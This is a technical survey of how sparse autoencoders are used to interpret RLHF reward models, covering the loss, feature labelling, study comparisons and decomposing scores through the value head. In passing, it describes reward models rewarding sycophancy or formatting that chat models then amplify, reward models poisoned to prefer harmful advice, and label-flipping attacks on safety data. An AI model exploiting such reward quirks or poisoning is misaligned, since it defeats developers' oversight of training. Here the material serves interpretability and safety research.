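# Sparse autoencoder features inside language-model reward models

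## Reward models and sparse autoencoders

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train the reward model to predict which of several responses people prefer, then train a chat model to produce responses that score highly. A sparse autoencoder is a much simpler network that interpretability researchers train on a model's internal activations to break them into parts a person can name. Since 2023, a small number of researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to reward models to find out which concepts inside them raise or lower the score.

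### From language model to reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of responses and train a reward model on those comparisons. Last, they sample responses from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and train the language model to produce responses that rate well. Developers use a reward model because a training run needs far more ratings than people can supply.

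The comparisons are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an influential version of the procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Every two responses in a ranking make a pair, so a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed about 73% of the time. A pair records which response was preferred but not why, so the reward model can learn to use anything in the text that happens to predict the preference.

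The reward model usually starts out as an ordinary pretrained language model. Such a model ends in a matrix that turns its last hidden state, the vector it has computed for the current token, into one number for every entry in the vocabulary, perhaps 50,000 in all. Developers remove that matrix and put a value head in its place: a linear layer with a single output. The head reads the hidden state at the last token of the response, because a language model works through text from left to right and only the last position has all of it in view. If h stands for that hidden state, the score of response y to prompt x is

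r(x, y) = w_r · h(x, y) + b_r

where w_r is the head's weight vector and b_r is a constant. The head multiplies each coordinate of h by the matching weight and adds up the results, so the score depends only on how far h extends along one direction, w_r. This is the reward direction.

Training also needs a rule that turns scores into predictions about people's choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and puts the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Setting p = e^r, and writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, gives

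P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the preferred response scores two points higher than the rejected one, the model gives it an 88% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the rejected response leads by two points. Training raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

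These formulas depend only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 6 and 4 give the same prediction and the same loss as scores of −3 and −5. The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that a term that depends only on the prompt drops out of the Bradley–Terry probability. A reward model could therefore add ten points to every answer to one prompt and subtract ten from every answer to another without changing any prediction. The OpenAI researchers had to choose a zero point by convention, so they shifted the scores to make responses written by their contractors average zero.

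A score on its own means very little. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, report that their reward model gave the answer "I don't know" a score of −7.19. That score is informative only when compared with the score of the correct answer to the same question, which was higher. Similarly, anything inside the model that contributes equally to both scores in a pair has no effect on which response scores higher, however large the contribution.

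### The residual stream and its neurons

These language models are transformers, which keep a running vector at each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for a word or a piece of one. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, while the multilayer perceptrons that alternate with them process each token separately. The value head computes the score from the last token's final vector, after a normalisation step, so a concept can affect the score only by changing that vector.

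Nobody can read that trace off the raw numbers. In the two reward models that *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined, the stream has 4,096 coordinates, and no single coordinate has to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, would not change the model's behavior.

Many neurons inside the perceptron layers are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, even though neurons look more promising as units because each one switches on and off by itself. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give one hypothesised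 cause, superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a direction in activation space. So many directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable as long as any given text involves only a few of the concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right account, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large stock, and with enough examples one might recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this in two stages. Its encoder turns the activation vector h into a long list of numbers f_1 to f_M, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from the list:

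f = ReLU(W_enc (h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = b + Σ f_i d_i

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_enc and b_enc are the encoder's weights and offsets, and b is a constant vector. Each d_i is a learned direction of length one, and together these directions form the dictionary. A feature is one dictionary entry, with its direction d_i and its activation f_i on a given input. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of h that the decoder fails to rebuild.

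The dictionary is much larger than the vector it describes. Riggs and Brinkmann learned about 32,000 features for a residual stream of roughly 4,000 dimensions, and considered 20 to 100 active features per input a good range. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million features for GPT-4.

In its basic form the autoencoder trains on a loss with two terms:

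L_SAE = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second term penalizes activation, so that the encoder uses few features at a time. The constant λ sets their relative weight. Neither term measures whether the features are meaningful, and sparsity is an imperfect proxy for this. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and still be of no interest. Neither term depends on the score either, so an autoencoder devotes its capacity to whatever is common in the activations, whether or not the value head uses it.

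Studies of reward models use several variants of the sparse autoencoder. The L1 autoencoder trains on the loss just given, whose penalty is the L1 norm of the activations. The TopK autoencoder, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models at scale, has no penalty; it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The Gated autoencoder, from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), calculates which features are on separately from how strong they are, and applies the penalty only to the first calculation.

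The newer designs address a bias known as shrinkage. An L1 autoencoder understates its activations because smaller activations lower its penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give an example with a single feature and λ = 1, in which the autoencoder returns 1/2 instead of the correct value, 1. Any explanation of a score that adds up feature activations will inherit that understatement.

No variant reconstructs a model's activations completely. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the output of their largest autoencoder in place of the real activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. They also found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in a dictionary can be dead, meaning that they stop activating on any text. A concept's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Rajamanoharan and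 colleagues note that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis turned out to be false.

### Putting names to features

The features in a trained dictionary come without labels. Each has an index number, a direction and a record of when it activates, but someone has to work out what it responds to. The manual way is to collect passages that activate the feature and look for what they share. For feature 11612, Riggs and Brinkmann concentrated on the passages whose score changed most when they removed the feature, and on that basis labelled it as a feature for saying "I don't know".

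Most researchers use a language model to interpret the features because there are tens of thousands of them. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) recorded the contexts that activated each feature and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe what they had in common. GPT-4o described one feature as relating to scientific calculations and programming concepts, and another as relating to ethical considerations.

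*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) summarises a procedure that Bills and colleagues devised for grading such descriptions. GPT-4 is given a series of tokens with the activation on each, on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes an explanation. It then predicts the activations as if the explanation were true. The explanation's grade is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

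An inaccurate explanation of a feature can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every instance of "stop" gets a high score because it includes all the cases where the feature is active, even though it also includes many where it is not. The problem is worse in larger dictionaries because they contain more specific features.

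The choice of texts can also mislead the labeller. In an early experiment, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tuned a small language model towards positive film reviews and had GPT-4 label 50 of its features. GPT-4 connected 21 of them with opinions or reviews of films. It gave similar labels to 13 of 50 features in the untuned model, so the 21 don't clearly show an effect of the tuning. A general language model is very unlikely to devote a quarter of its features to cinema. The sample texts were all film reviews, so a feature for negative opinion of any kind would have looked like a feature for bad films.

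### What researchers ask of a reward model

A feature's label describes what the feature responds to, but not whether the score rises or falls when the feature is active, which is the main thing to find out for a reward model. Riggs and Brinkmann ask whether the model does what its designers intended, which is to reward helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty and not to reward deception or sycophancy. Before anyone checks, it might also lower the score for curse words and raise it for words about weddings.

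The chat model is trained to increase the reward model's score. If the reward model gives higher scores for some superficial trait, training will push the chat model towards that trait, and Nadaf warns that the resulting model often shows it in amplified form. Experiments can establish how much a feature changes the score. Whether the designers would have wanted that change depends on what the feature represents, so an overly broad label can lead researchers to misjudge an effect they measured correctly.

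Nadaf argues that sparse autoencoder features are in some respects easier to study in a reward model than in a chat model. A chat model produces a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens, and the analyst has to decide which of them to explain, whereas a reward model produces one number. Many interpretability methods also need two matched inputs that differ in the property under study, and every preference pair already supplies two responses to the same prompt. The architecture also fixes the reward direction, w_r, so its dot product with a feature's direction, w_r · d_i, gives a first indication of whether the feature raises or lowers the score, without running the model.

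Some reward models don't have a single reward direction. ArmoRM, one of the two models Nadaf tested, scores a response on 19 objectives and weights them differently depending on the prompt. Nadaf's software instead uses the average of the 19 objectives' directions.

### Chronology

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* first appeared in September 2023, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed on 4 October with a dictionary for a one-layer transformer. In the same year, Marks and colleagues made the first attempts to connect such dictionaries with human feedback. They examined small language models after RLHF and had no separate reward model to study; in their sentiment experiments, the reward came from a list of rated words. In 2024, Riggs and Brinkmann trained Gated autoencoders on six layers of an open reward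 model with 7 billion parameters.

Methods designed specifically for reward models appeared in 2025. *SAFER* (July 2025) compares preferred and rejected responses to find safety-related features. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (August 2025) looks for features behind undeserved high scores in reward models that grade each step of a chain of reasoning. Also in August, Zhang and colleagues presented SARM, a reward model that computes its score directly from sparse features. SparseRM, also from 2025, is another reward model built on such features.

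Work in 2026 has mostly focused on diagnosing and repairing existing reward models. *SteerRM* (2026), from March, suppresses features tied to formatting without retraining. In April, Nadaf released a software library for analyzing reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), from May, uses features to detect and correct cases in which a meaning-preserving change to a text, such as a paraphrase, reverses the model's preference.

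## Which activations the dictionary is trained on

A sparse autoencoder can learn only what its training activations contain. To build one for a reward model, researchers choose which model, layer, tokens and text to take activations from, how many features the dictionary has, and how many can be active at once. There is no standard method, and the five below differ on almost every point. "Hidden size" means the number of coordinates in the residual stream.

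| Study | Model recorded | Layers | Tokens and text | Features | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs and Brinkmann | Reward model, 6.9 billion parameters | 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20 | 125 million tokens of web text and preference data | About 32,000 per layer, Gated | Varies; 20 to 100 considered good |
| *SAFER* | Reward models, 1 and 3 billion parameters | Three quarters of the way up | 100 million tokens of web text, then sentence-final tokens from safety preference pairs | 16,384, TopK | 64 |
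| Zhang and colleagues (SARM) | Language models before reward training, 3 and 8 billion parameters | Halfway up | Sentence-final tokens from 50 million sequences of web text | 16 times the hidden size, TopK | 3/64 of the hidden size |
| *SteerRM* | Base language model, 8 billion parameters | 0 to 9 | No new training; public dictionaries | 131,072 per layer, TopK | 34 to 50 on average |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Four reward models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | 12 | 16 million tokens of preference data | 16,384, Gated | Varies |

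### The reward model or the language model behind it

Reward training changes the network, so there is a case for training the dictionary on the reward model's own activations. A dictionary fitted to the original language model can't contain a concept that forms only during reward training.

Nobody knows how often this happens. Riggs and Brinkmann suspect that a reward model mostly reuses concepts from pretraining, perhaps altering them a little or combining them differently, but they call this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. If they are right, a dictionary for the original model should work nearly as well, and some good ones are free to download. *SteerRM* uses Llama Scope, a collection of 256 dictionaries covering all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds small reward models from the features in Llama Scope and in Gemma Scope, a similar collection for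 Google's Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope has no dictionaries for the instruction-tuned version of the smallest model it used, so *SparseRM* applied the ones for the pretrained version.

*SteerRM* tested this kind of substitution by running real user queries through the base model and through Skywork-Reward, a reward model from the same family, and comparing how well the same dictionaries reconstructed each model's activations. For residual-stream dictionaries, the reconstruction error and the number of active features were close in the two models. Dictionaries for MLP outputs transferred less reliably, so *SteerRM* did not use them.

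A similar reconstruction error is only indirect evidence that the dictionary has the right features. A concept that takes up a tiny part of the activation vector can still change the score a lot, but a dictionary that misses it would have almost the same error. None of the five studies ran a more direct test, which would be to train two dictionaries of the same size at the same layer, one on each model, and compare what can be learned about the score from each.

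A shared dictionary makes it easier to compare reward models, because a feature such as 10175 has the same direction in all of them. *SteerRM* selected ten formatting features using Skywork-Reward and suppressed the same ten in five other reward models. In all five, accuracy rose on comparisons where the wrong answer had the better formatting, although overall accuracy fell in four. Separate dictionaries for each model would have required first working out which features corresponded.

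Saving compute is a weaker reason to borrow a dictionary, at least for a single layer of a small model. Training the dictionary and extracting the features for *SAFER* took about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, compared with about 150 hours for training the reward models used to test the method.

SARM is an intermediate case. Zhang and colleagues train the dictionary on a language model, then freeze the encoder and train the layers below it on preference pairs, so the encoder ends up receiving somewhat different activations from those it was trained on. After this training, they collect the texts used to label the features, so the labels at least describe what each feature responds to in the finished reward model.

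### Early and late layers

A feature in the last layer affects the score most directly, while a feature in an earlier layer affects it only through the layers after it. This is a reason to train the dictionary on late layers, but those layers are harder to decompose. Riggs and Brinkmann found their dictionaries for later layers less accurate and less interpretable than those for earlier layers, and they suggest that a reward model's late activations may not be sums of a few directions.

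*SteerRM* stops at layer 9 because the Llama Scope dictionaries fit much worse after that layer, and it attributes the poor fit to reward training having changed the later layers. That is probably not the whole explanation, since Riggs and Brinkmann also had trouble with later layers even though they trained their dictionaries on the reward model itself.

Searching only the early layers also limits what a study can conclude about where features are. *SteerRM* reports that formatting features are concentrated in layers 1 to 3, but it searched only the first ten layers, so it can't rule out formatting features in the other 22.

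Three of the studies compared layers. *SAFER* used features to pick out the preference pairs that most strongly favour safe responses, flipped the labels on those pairs, and trained a new reward model on the result. The better the features are at finding such pairs, the lower the new model scores on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Without any flipping, the smaller model scored 92.3. With 5% of labels flipped, it scored 80.1 when the features came from layer 4, 73.5 for layer 8, 71.8 for layer 12 and 63.4 for layer 16, the last. With only 0.5% flipped, layer 12 had the largest effect and layer 16 had less effect than layer 8. Layer 4 had the least effect in both cases, but the order of the other layers was not consistent.

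Zhang and colleagues saw a steeper change with depth. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.2 with the dictionary at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10, 62.5 at layer 14 and 64.2 at layer 21. But SARM discards all the layers above the dictionary, so moving the dictionary down also makes the reward model smaller. The low scores at layers 7 and 10 may be due more to the missing layers than to the quality of the features.

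*Preference Instability in Reward Models* compared layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 on a different task, detecting paraphrases that had reversed a reward model's preference. Earlier layers did slightly better. The best layer may well depend on the concept, because paraphrasing changes the wording, which a transformer represents in its early layers, while judging whether an answer is safe requires understanding the whole answer.

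### The size of the dictionary, and chance

The number of features matters surprisingly little for accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues varied the dictionary from 8 to 32 times the hidden size, the RewardBench 2 score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9. Varying the number of active features from 48 to 240 kept it between 62.0 and 62.9. (One entry is doubtful: the results for the largest dictionary match those for a dictionary at layer 28 in every category but one, so one row may be a copying error.)

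Dictionary size made more difference in *SAFER*, but in no consistent direction. With 5% of labels flipped, the safety score was 71.8 for the standard dictionary of 16,384 features, 65.0 for one half that size and 68.4 for one twice as large. The lower scores mean that both alternatives found the important pairs better than the standard dictionary did. With 0.5% flipped, both did worse than the standard dictionary.

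These tests measure how useful the features are as a group. Dictionary size matters more for reading them one by one, and *SteerRM* uses Llama Scope's dictionaries of 131,072 features instead of its smaller ones because they give finer detail.

Chance also affects which features a dictionary contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. TopK autoencoders varied more from run to run than L1 autoencoders, and *SAFER*, SARM and Llama Scope all use TopK.

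An individual feature can still be real. If removing its direction lowers the reward model's score, that effect is a property of the reward model, regardless of which training run found the direction. Lists of features are less reliable. *SAFER* identifies 32 safety-related features, but a second run with the same settings could produce a different list.

### Every token or the last token of each sentence

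Autoencoders usually train on the activations at every token. Zhang and colleagues argue that this suits reward models poorly, because features learned from every token often describe individual words, whereas a reward model has to judge a whole response. They cite Lindsey and colleagues' finding that language models have distinctive activations at the last token of a sentence, which is usually a punctuation mark. A full stop means little by itself, so the activations there probably represent the text before it.

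SARM's dictionary therefore trains only on sentence-final tokens. The training text has about a billion tokens in 50 million sequences, so the dictionary learns from roughly one token in twenty. Training on these tokens also suits the finished reward model, which applies the dictionary only to the last token of the response. That token has more in common with the end of a sentence than with a typical word in the middle.

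To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a second dictionary on every token and built an otherwise identical reward model with it. This model scored 71.5 on RewardBench 2, while the one whose dictionary was trained on sentence-final tokens scored 73.6. A version whose encoder started from random weights scored 68.4, so training either dictionary helped.

The overall score, an average of six categories, rose from 71.5 to 73.6. More than half of that improvement came from Ties, the category for questions with several acceptable answers, where the score rose from 72.5 to 79.6. The Safety score fell from 92.9 to 91.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sentence-final training produces more abstract features. The benchmark results are compatible with that conclusion, but they measure the reward model's accuracy rather than the abstractness of its features.

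The evidence from *SAFER* is weaker. Here the researchers used the features to find the preference pairs that least support safe behaviour, removed them, and trained a new reward model on the rest. If the features are good, the safety score should rise. The scores for the smaller model, which started at 92.30, were:

| Pairs removed | Dictionary tuned on every token | Dictionary tuned on sentence-final tokens |
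|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92.30 | 93.06 |
| 4% | 93.11 | 94.20 |
| 8% | 92.70 | 92.86 |

For the larger model, with 8% removed, the two methods scored almost the same, at 94.86 and 94.83. The biggest gap in the table is about one point, which could easily be noise, because the smaller model's score ranged from 91.22 to 92.97 when the researchers removed different numbers of pairs at random. *SAFER* also gives two different scores, 92.86 and 93.38, for what appears to be the same experiment with 8% removed. Sentence-final tokens are a reasonable choice, but the support for them comes mainly from SARM.

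### General text or preference data

Refusals are rare in web text but common in chatbot conversations, so the text used to train a dictionary should affect how many of its features represent refusal.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* confirms this for a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Arditi and colleagues had shown that chat models have a refusal direction, a single direction in activation space closely tied to whether the model refuses a request. Dictionaries trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features, because they either lacked the concept or spread it across many features. The feature most closely related to refusal was coarse and less effective than the refusal direction itself at changing the model's behavior. Dictionaries trained on chat data rebuilt the direction better and had more useful refusal features.

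*SAFER* has the closest equivalent for reward models. Its dictionary first trains on general web text and then on safety preference pairs. The researchers repeated the label-flipping experiment with a dictionary that had gone through only the general stage. Lower safety scores again mean that the features were better at finding the pairs that matter:

| Labels flipped | General dictionary | Safety-tuned dictionary | Difference |
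|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91.1 | 83.1 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 88.1 | 79.7 | 8.4 |
| 2.5% | 85.1 | 78.1 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 73.8 | 71.8 | 2.0 |

The tuned dictionary has a large advantage when the researchers flip few labels, but most of it is gone at 5%. A likely reason is that the general dictionary also has safety features but ranks the pairs less precisely. The dataset has about 102,000 pairs, so flipping 0.5% means choosing the best 500 or so, and a rough ranking will miss many of them. At 5%, the researchers flip about 5,100 pairs, enough for even a rough ranking to include many of the pairs that matter.

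Some of the narrowing may be due to the particular settings used. The researchers also tried eleven variations on the tuned version, each changing one setting, such as the layer or the dictionary size. At 5%, eight of the eleven lowered the safety score further than the standard settings did, so the gap between the general and tuned dictionaries would have been wider with most of the variations. At 0.5%, the general dictionary had less effect than the standard settings and all eleven variations, so the advantage of tuning at low flip rates doesn't depend on one configuration.

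Removing pairs instead of flipping labels gave mixed results. With 4% removed, the tuned dictionary scored higher than the general one (94.2 to 90.3), but with 8% removed it scored slightly lower (92.9 to 93.5). The comparison also changes two things at once, because the second stage introduces both safety data and sentence-final tokens.

A dictionary has a fixed number of features, so if tuning makes more of them distinguish between kinds of refusal, fewer are left for computer code, arithmetic or poetry. The reward model still scores responses containing code, arithmetic or poetry, and an analyst who relies on the tuned dictionary may miss what affects those scores.

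*Preference Instability in Reward Models* provides weak evidence of this drawback. The researchers trained the dictionaries only on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, then trained classifiers on either the features or the raw activations to detect paraphrases that had reversed a preference. On Anthropic's dialogues, the features were 38 to 44 percentage points more accurate than the raw activations, depending on the reward model. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that people often get wrong, the advantage was 11 to 17 points. The smaller advantage is consistent with a dictionary that suits dialogues better than factual questions, but the raw activations were also much more accurate on TruthfulQA, which left less room for improvement.

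Training on preference data can also make a dictionary reflect the quirks of one dataset. *SAFER* uses the same two safety datasets to train the reward model, tune the dictionary and determine which features count as safety-related. If the preferred responses in those datasets share some irrelevant habit, the dictionary is more likely to have a feature for it, and that feature will seem important. To guard against this, *SAFER* has GPT-4o rate each leading feature's relevance to safety. This should remove obviously irrelevant features but may not catch a habit that occurs mostly in refusals.

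*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trained a dictionary for a language model on 2,000 reasoning texts, 1,000 chosen for their high rewards and 1,000 for their low ones. The high-reward texts were also longer, so a feature that separates the two groups might track length or whether the solution was finished, rather than the quality of the reasoning.

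One compromise is to train the dictionary on both web text and preference data. Riggs and Brinkmann used them together, while *SAFER* uses them one after the other. Training in sequence risks overwriting features learned in the first stage. *SAFER* does not report how well the tuned dictionary reconstructs the reward model's activations on ordinary text, which would show how much the dictionary lost in the second stage.

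## Reading a feature's contribution from the value head

Once a dictionary has been trained, arithmetic on the weights shows which features raise the score, and it takes less compute than any other method. The value head is linear, so if its input is written as a sum, the score splits into a matching sum. Nadaf built the reward-lens library around this fact.

### The decomposition

Suppose the dictionary describes h, the vector that the value head multiplies by w_r. Writing e for the reconstruction error, the autoencoder gives

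h = Σ f_i d_i + b + e

and substituting this into r = w_r · h + b_r gives

r = Σ f_i (w_r · d_i) + w_r · b + b_r + w_r · e

The dot product w_r · d_i is the feature's reward alignment, the number of points the score gains for each unit of the feature's activation. One matrix multiplication gives the alignment of every feature in the dictionary. Multiplying a feature's alignment by its activation f_i on a particular response gives its contribution to that response's score.

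The terms w_r · b and b_r are the same for every response. Nadaf drops the last term, w_r · e, which makes the equation an approximation. The approximation is not always close. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a case in which 74% of the output of a linear detector for cheating in code came from the reconstruction error.

In a preference pair the constants cancel, which leaves

r(A) − r(B) ≈ Σ (w_r · d_i) (f_i(A) − f_i(B))

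A feature's contribution to the gap between two responses is therefore its alignment times the difference in its activation.

Here is an example with three coordinates and three features. Let w_r = (1, 0.5, −1), and let the features have the directions d_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and d_3 = (0.8, 0, 0.6). The alignment of feature 1 is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 × 0 = 1.0, and the others follow in the same way. With both constants set to zero, response A scores 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2 and response B scores 1 × 1.0 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. The gap of 2.7 splits up as follows:

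| Feature | Reward alignment | Activation on A | Activation on B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Feature 2 contributes most, although its alignment is only half as large as feature 1's and it is inactive on A. A scores higher mainly because B contains something that lowers its score.

A list of alignments therefore shows which features could affect the score, but the activations determine which of them do. Alignments alone can miss even a large change in a model's preferences. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two reward models on 1,000 preference pairs about medicine or finance, with the harmful advice labeled as preferred. On test pairs from eight domains, the models never scored the harmful response higher before fine-tuning, but did so in roughly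 88% to 98% of pairs afterwards. The fine-tuning changed the vectors that reach the value head but barely changed the head itself, turning w_r by less than half a degree. Puri and Prakash did not use sparse autoencoders, but with a dictionary trained before the fine-tuning, an analyst would calculate nearly the same alignments for the original model and for the one with reversed preferences.

### The final normalisation

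The derivation assumed that the dictionary describes the exact vector that the value head multiplies. Usually it describes the residual stream, and a normalisation step comes between the two. In reward models built on Llama, which include both of those Nadaf tested, this step divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The score is really

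r = w_r′ · h / s(h) + b_r

where s(h) is the root mean square of h, and w_r′ is w_r with the learned constants multiplied in.

Nadaf treats the normalisation as part of w_r. This is exact for the learned constants, which are the same for every response, but not for the divisor s(h), which differs between responses. In the example, A's vector is (2.0, 1.6, 0.6) and B's is (0.6, 2.6, 2.4), so their divisors are 1.52 and 2.07. If the learned constants all equal 1, the scores become 1.45 and −0.24. The three features now contribute 0.83, 0.72 and 0.13 to the gap, so feature 1 contributes more than feature 2, reversing their order. Features that are equally active on both responses also no longer cancel, because the model divides their contributions by different numbers.

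A feature also affects the divisor. Removing feature 2 from B makes B's vector much shorter, which lowers the divisor to 0.58 and raises B's score to 1.73. Based on the feature's contribution alone, the score should rise by only 0.72, to 0.48. This example exaggerates the problem because its vectors have only three coordinates. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates and dozens of active features, one feature normally accounts for much less of the vector's length.

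The effect of the rescaling depends on how much the divisors of two competing responses differ. Puri and Prakash report that the vectors for harmful and sound responses had almost the same length, but this does not establish that the divisors were similar. Their formula for the score multiplies the vector directly by w_r, which implies that they measured length after the normalisation, when lengths should be similar anyway. The simplest remedy is to train the dictionary on the normalised vectors, which makes the decomposition exact apart from the reconstruction error.

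### Features in earlier layers

The reading can be more misleading at a middle layer. A feature written at layer 12 stays in the residual stream to the end unless a later layer cancels it. The alignment w_r · d_i measures this direct effect on the score but leaves out everything that later layers compute from the feature.

Suppose a middle-layer feature has an alignment of −0.5, and for each unit of it, a later layer adds one unit of a direction whose alignment is 1.0. The feature's total effect is then +0.5 per unit, opposite in sign to its alignment. Later layers can also erase a feature. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises this objection to the corresponding method for ordinary language models, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the output weights.

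The value head takes its input only from the last token, so a feature that activates on a curse word in the middle of a response doesn't directly affect the score. It can lower the score only if attention layers carry that information to the last token, where it may be represented along a different direction.

Nadaf's measurements suggest that much of the relevant computation happens late. The library's Reward Lens multiplies the last token's stream by w_r after every layer and tracks the gap between the two responses. In Skywork-Reward, which has a single reward direction, the gap first reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached that point between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, depending on the type of preference, with far more variation from pair to pair. In both models, the final MLP was among the ten largest direct contributors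 in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each type of preference that Nadaf reports.

All five studies compared above took their main dictionaries from earlier layers, where a feature's alignment with w_r is weak evidence of its eventual effect on the score. SARM avoids this problem because its value head takes the features as direct input. For other reward models, a feature's direct contribution suggests an effect that still has to be tested. Nadaf's documentation recommends using direct contributions only for exploration, because they did not predict how the score changed when Nadaf intervened on the same components.

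### Reward models with several objectives

ArmoRM poses a different problem because the weights on its 19 objectives change with the prompt. A separate network produces these weights, which add up to one. ArmoRM uses them to combine the objectives' scores and applies another matrix to correct for known biases.

Averaging the 19 directions, as the library does by default, can give the wrong sign. Suppose a model has two objectives, helpfulness and safety, and a feature's alignment is 1.0 with the first and −0.5 with the second. The average is 0.25. If the weights for a prompt are 80% helpfulness and 20% safety, the feature's real alignment is 0.7. If those weights are reversed, it is −0.2.

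ArmoRM has no single list of alignments that holds for every prompt, but the decomposition can still work for one prompt at a time. The weights depend only on the prompt, so both responses in a pair get the same ones, and everything after that is linear. An analyst could run the weighting network, combine the 19 directions using those weights, and use the result in place of w_r. Nadaf's library can return the 19 directions separately for such analyses, but it does not support reward models with nonlinear heads.

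### What the library includes

The library works with any reward model on the Hugging Face platform that has a standard linear value head, and it includes adapters for several model families. Its sparse autoencoder code records activations at a chosen layer, trains a TopK dictionary and calculates each feature's reward alignment. It then lists the features with the highest and lowest alignments, with how often each one activates and which inputs activate it most. Nadaf estimates that training a dictionary for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 to 24 hours on one A100 data-centre graphics card.

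Nadaf has not published results from this part of the library. The closest experiment used concept directions instead of SAE features. An SAE learns its directions without predefined concepts, but Nadaf chose six concepts in advance and wrote or selected pairs of responses that differ in each. To compute a concept's direction, v, Nadaf subtracted the final-layer vector of one response in each pair from that of the other, averaged the differences over the pairs, and scaled the result to length one.

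Nadaf then measured alignment, defined in this experiment as the cosine of the angle between v and w_r, which is their dot product divided by the length of w_r. (In the worked example, w_r has length 1.5, so feature 1's alignment of 1.0 corresponds to a cosine of 0.67.) Nadaf also measured a dose-response slope by adding v to the last token's stream in six amounts from −2 to 2 units, recording the change in the score each time, and fitting a line.

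| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: slope | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

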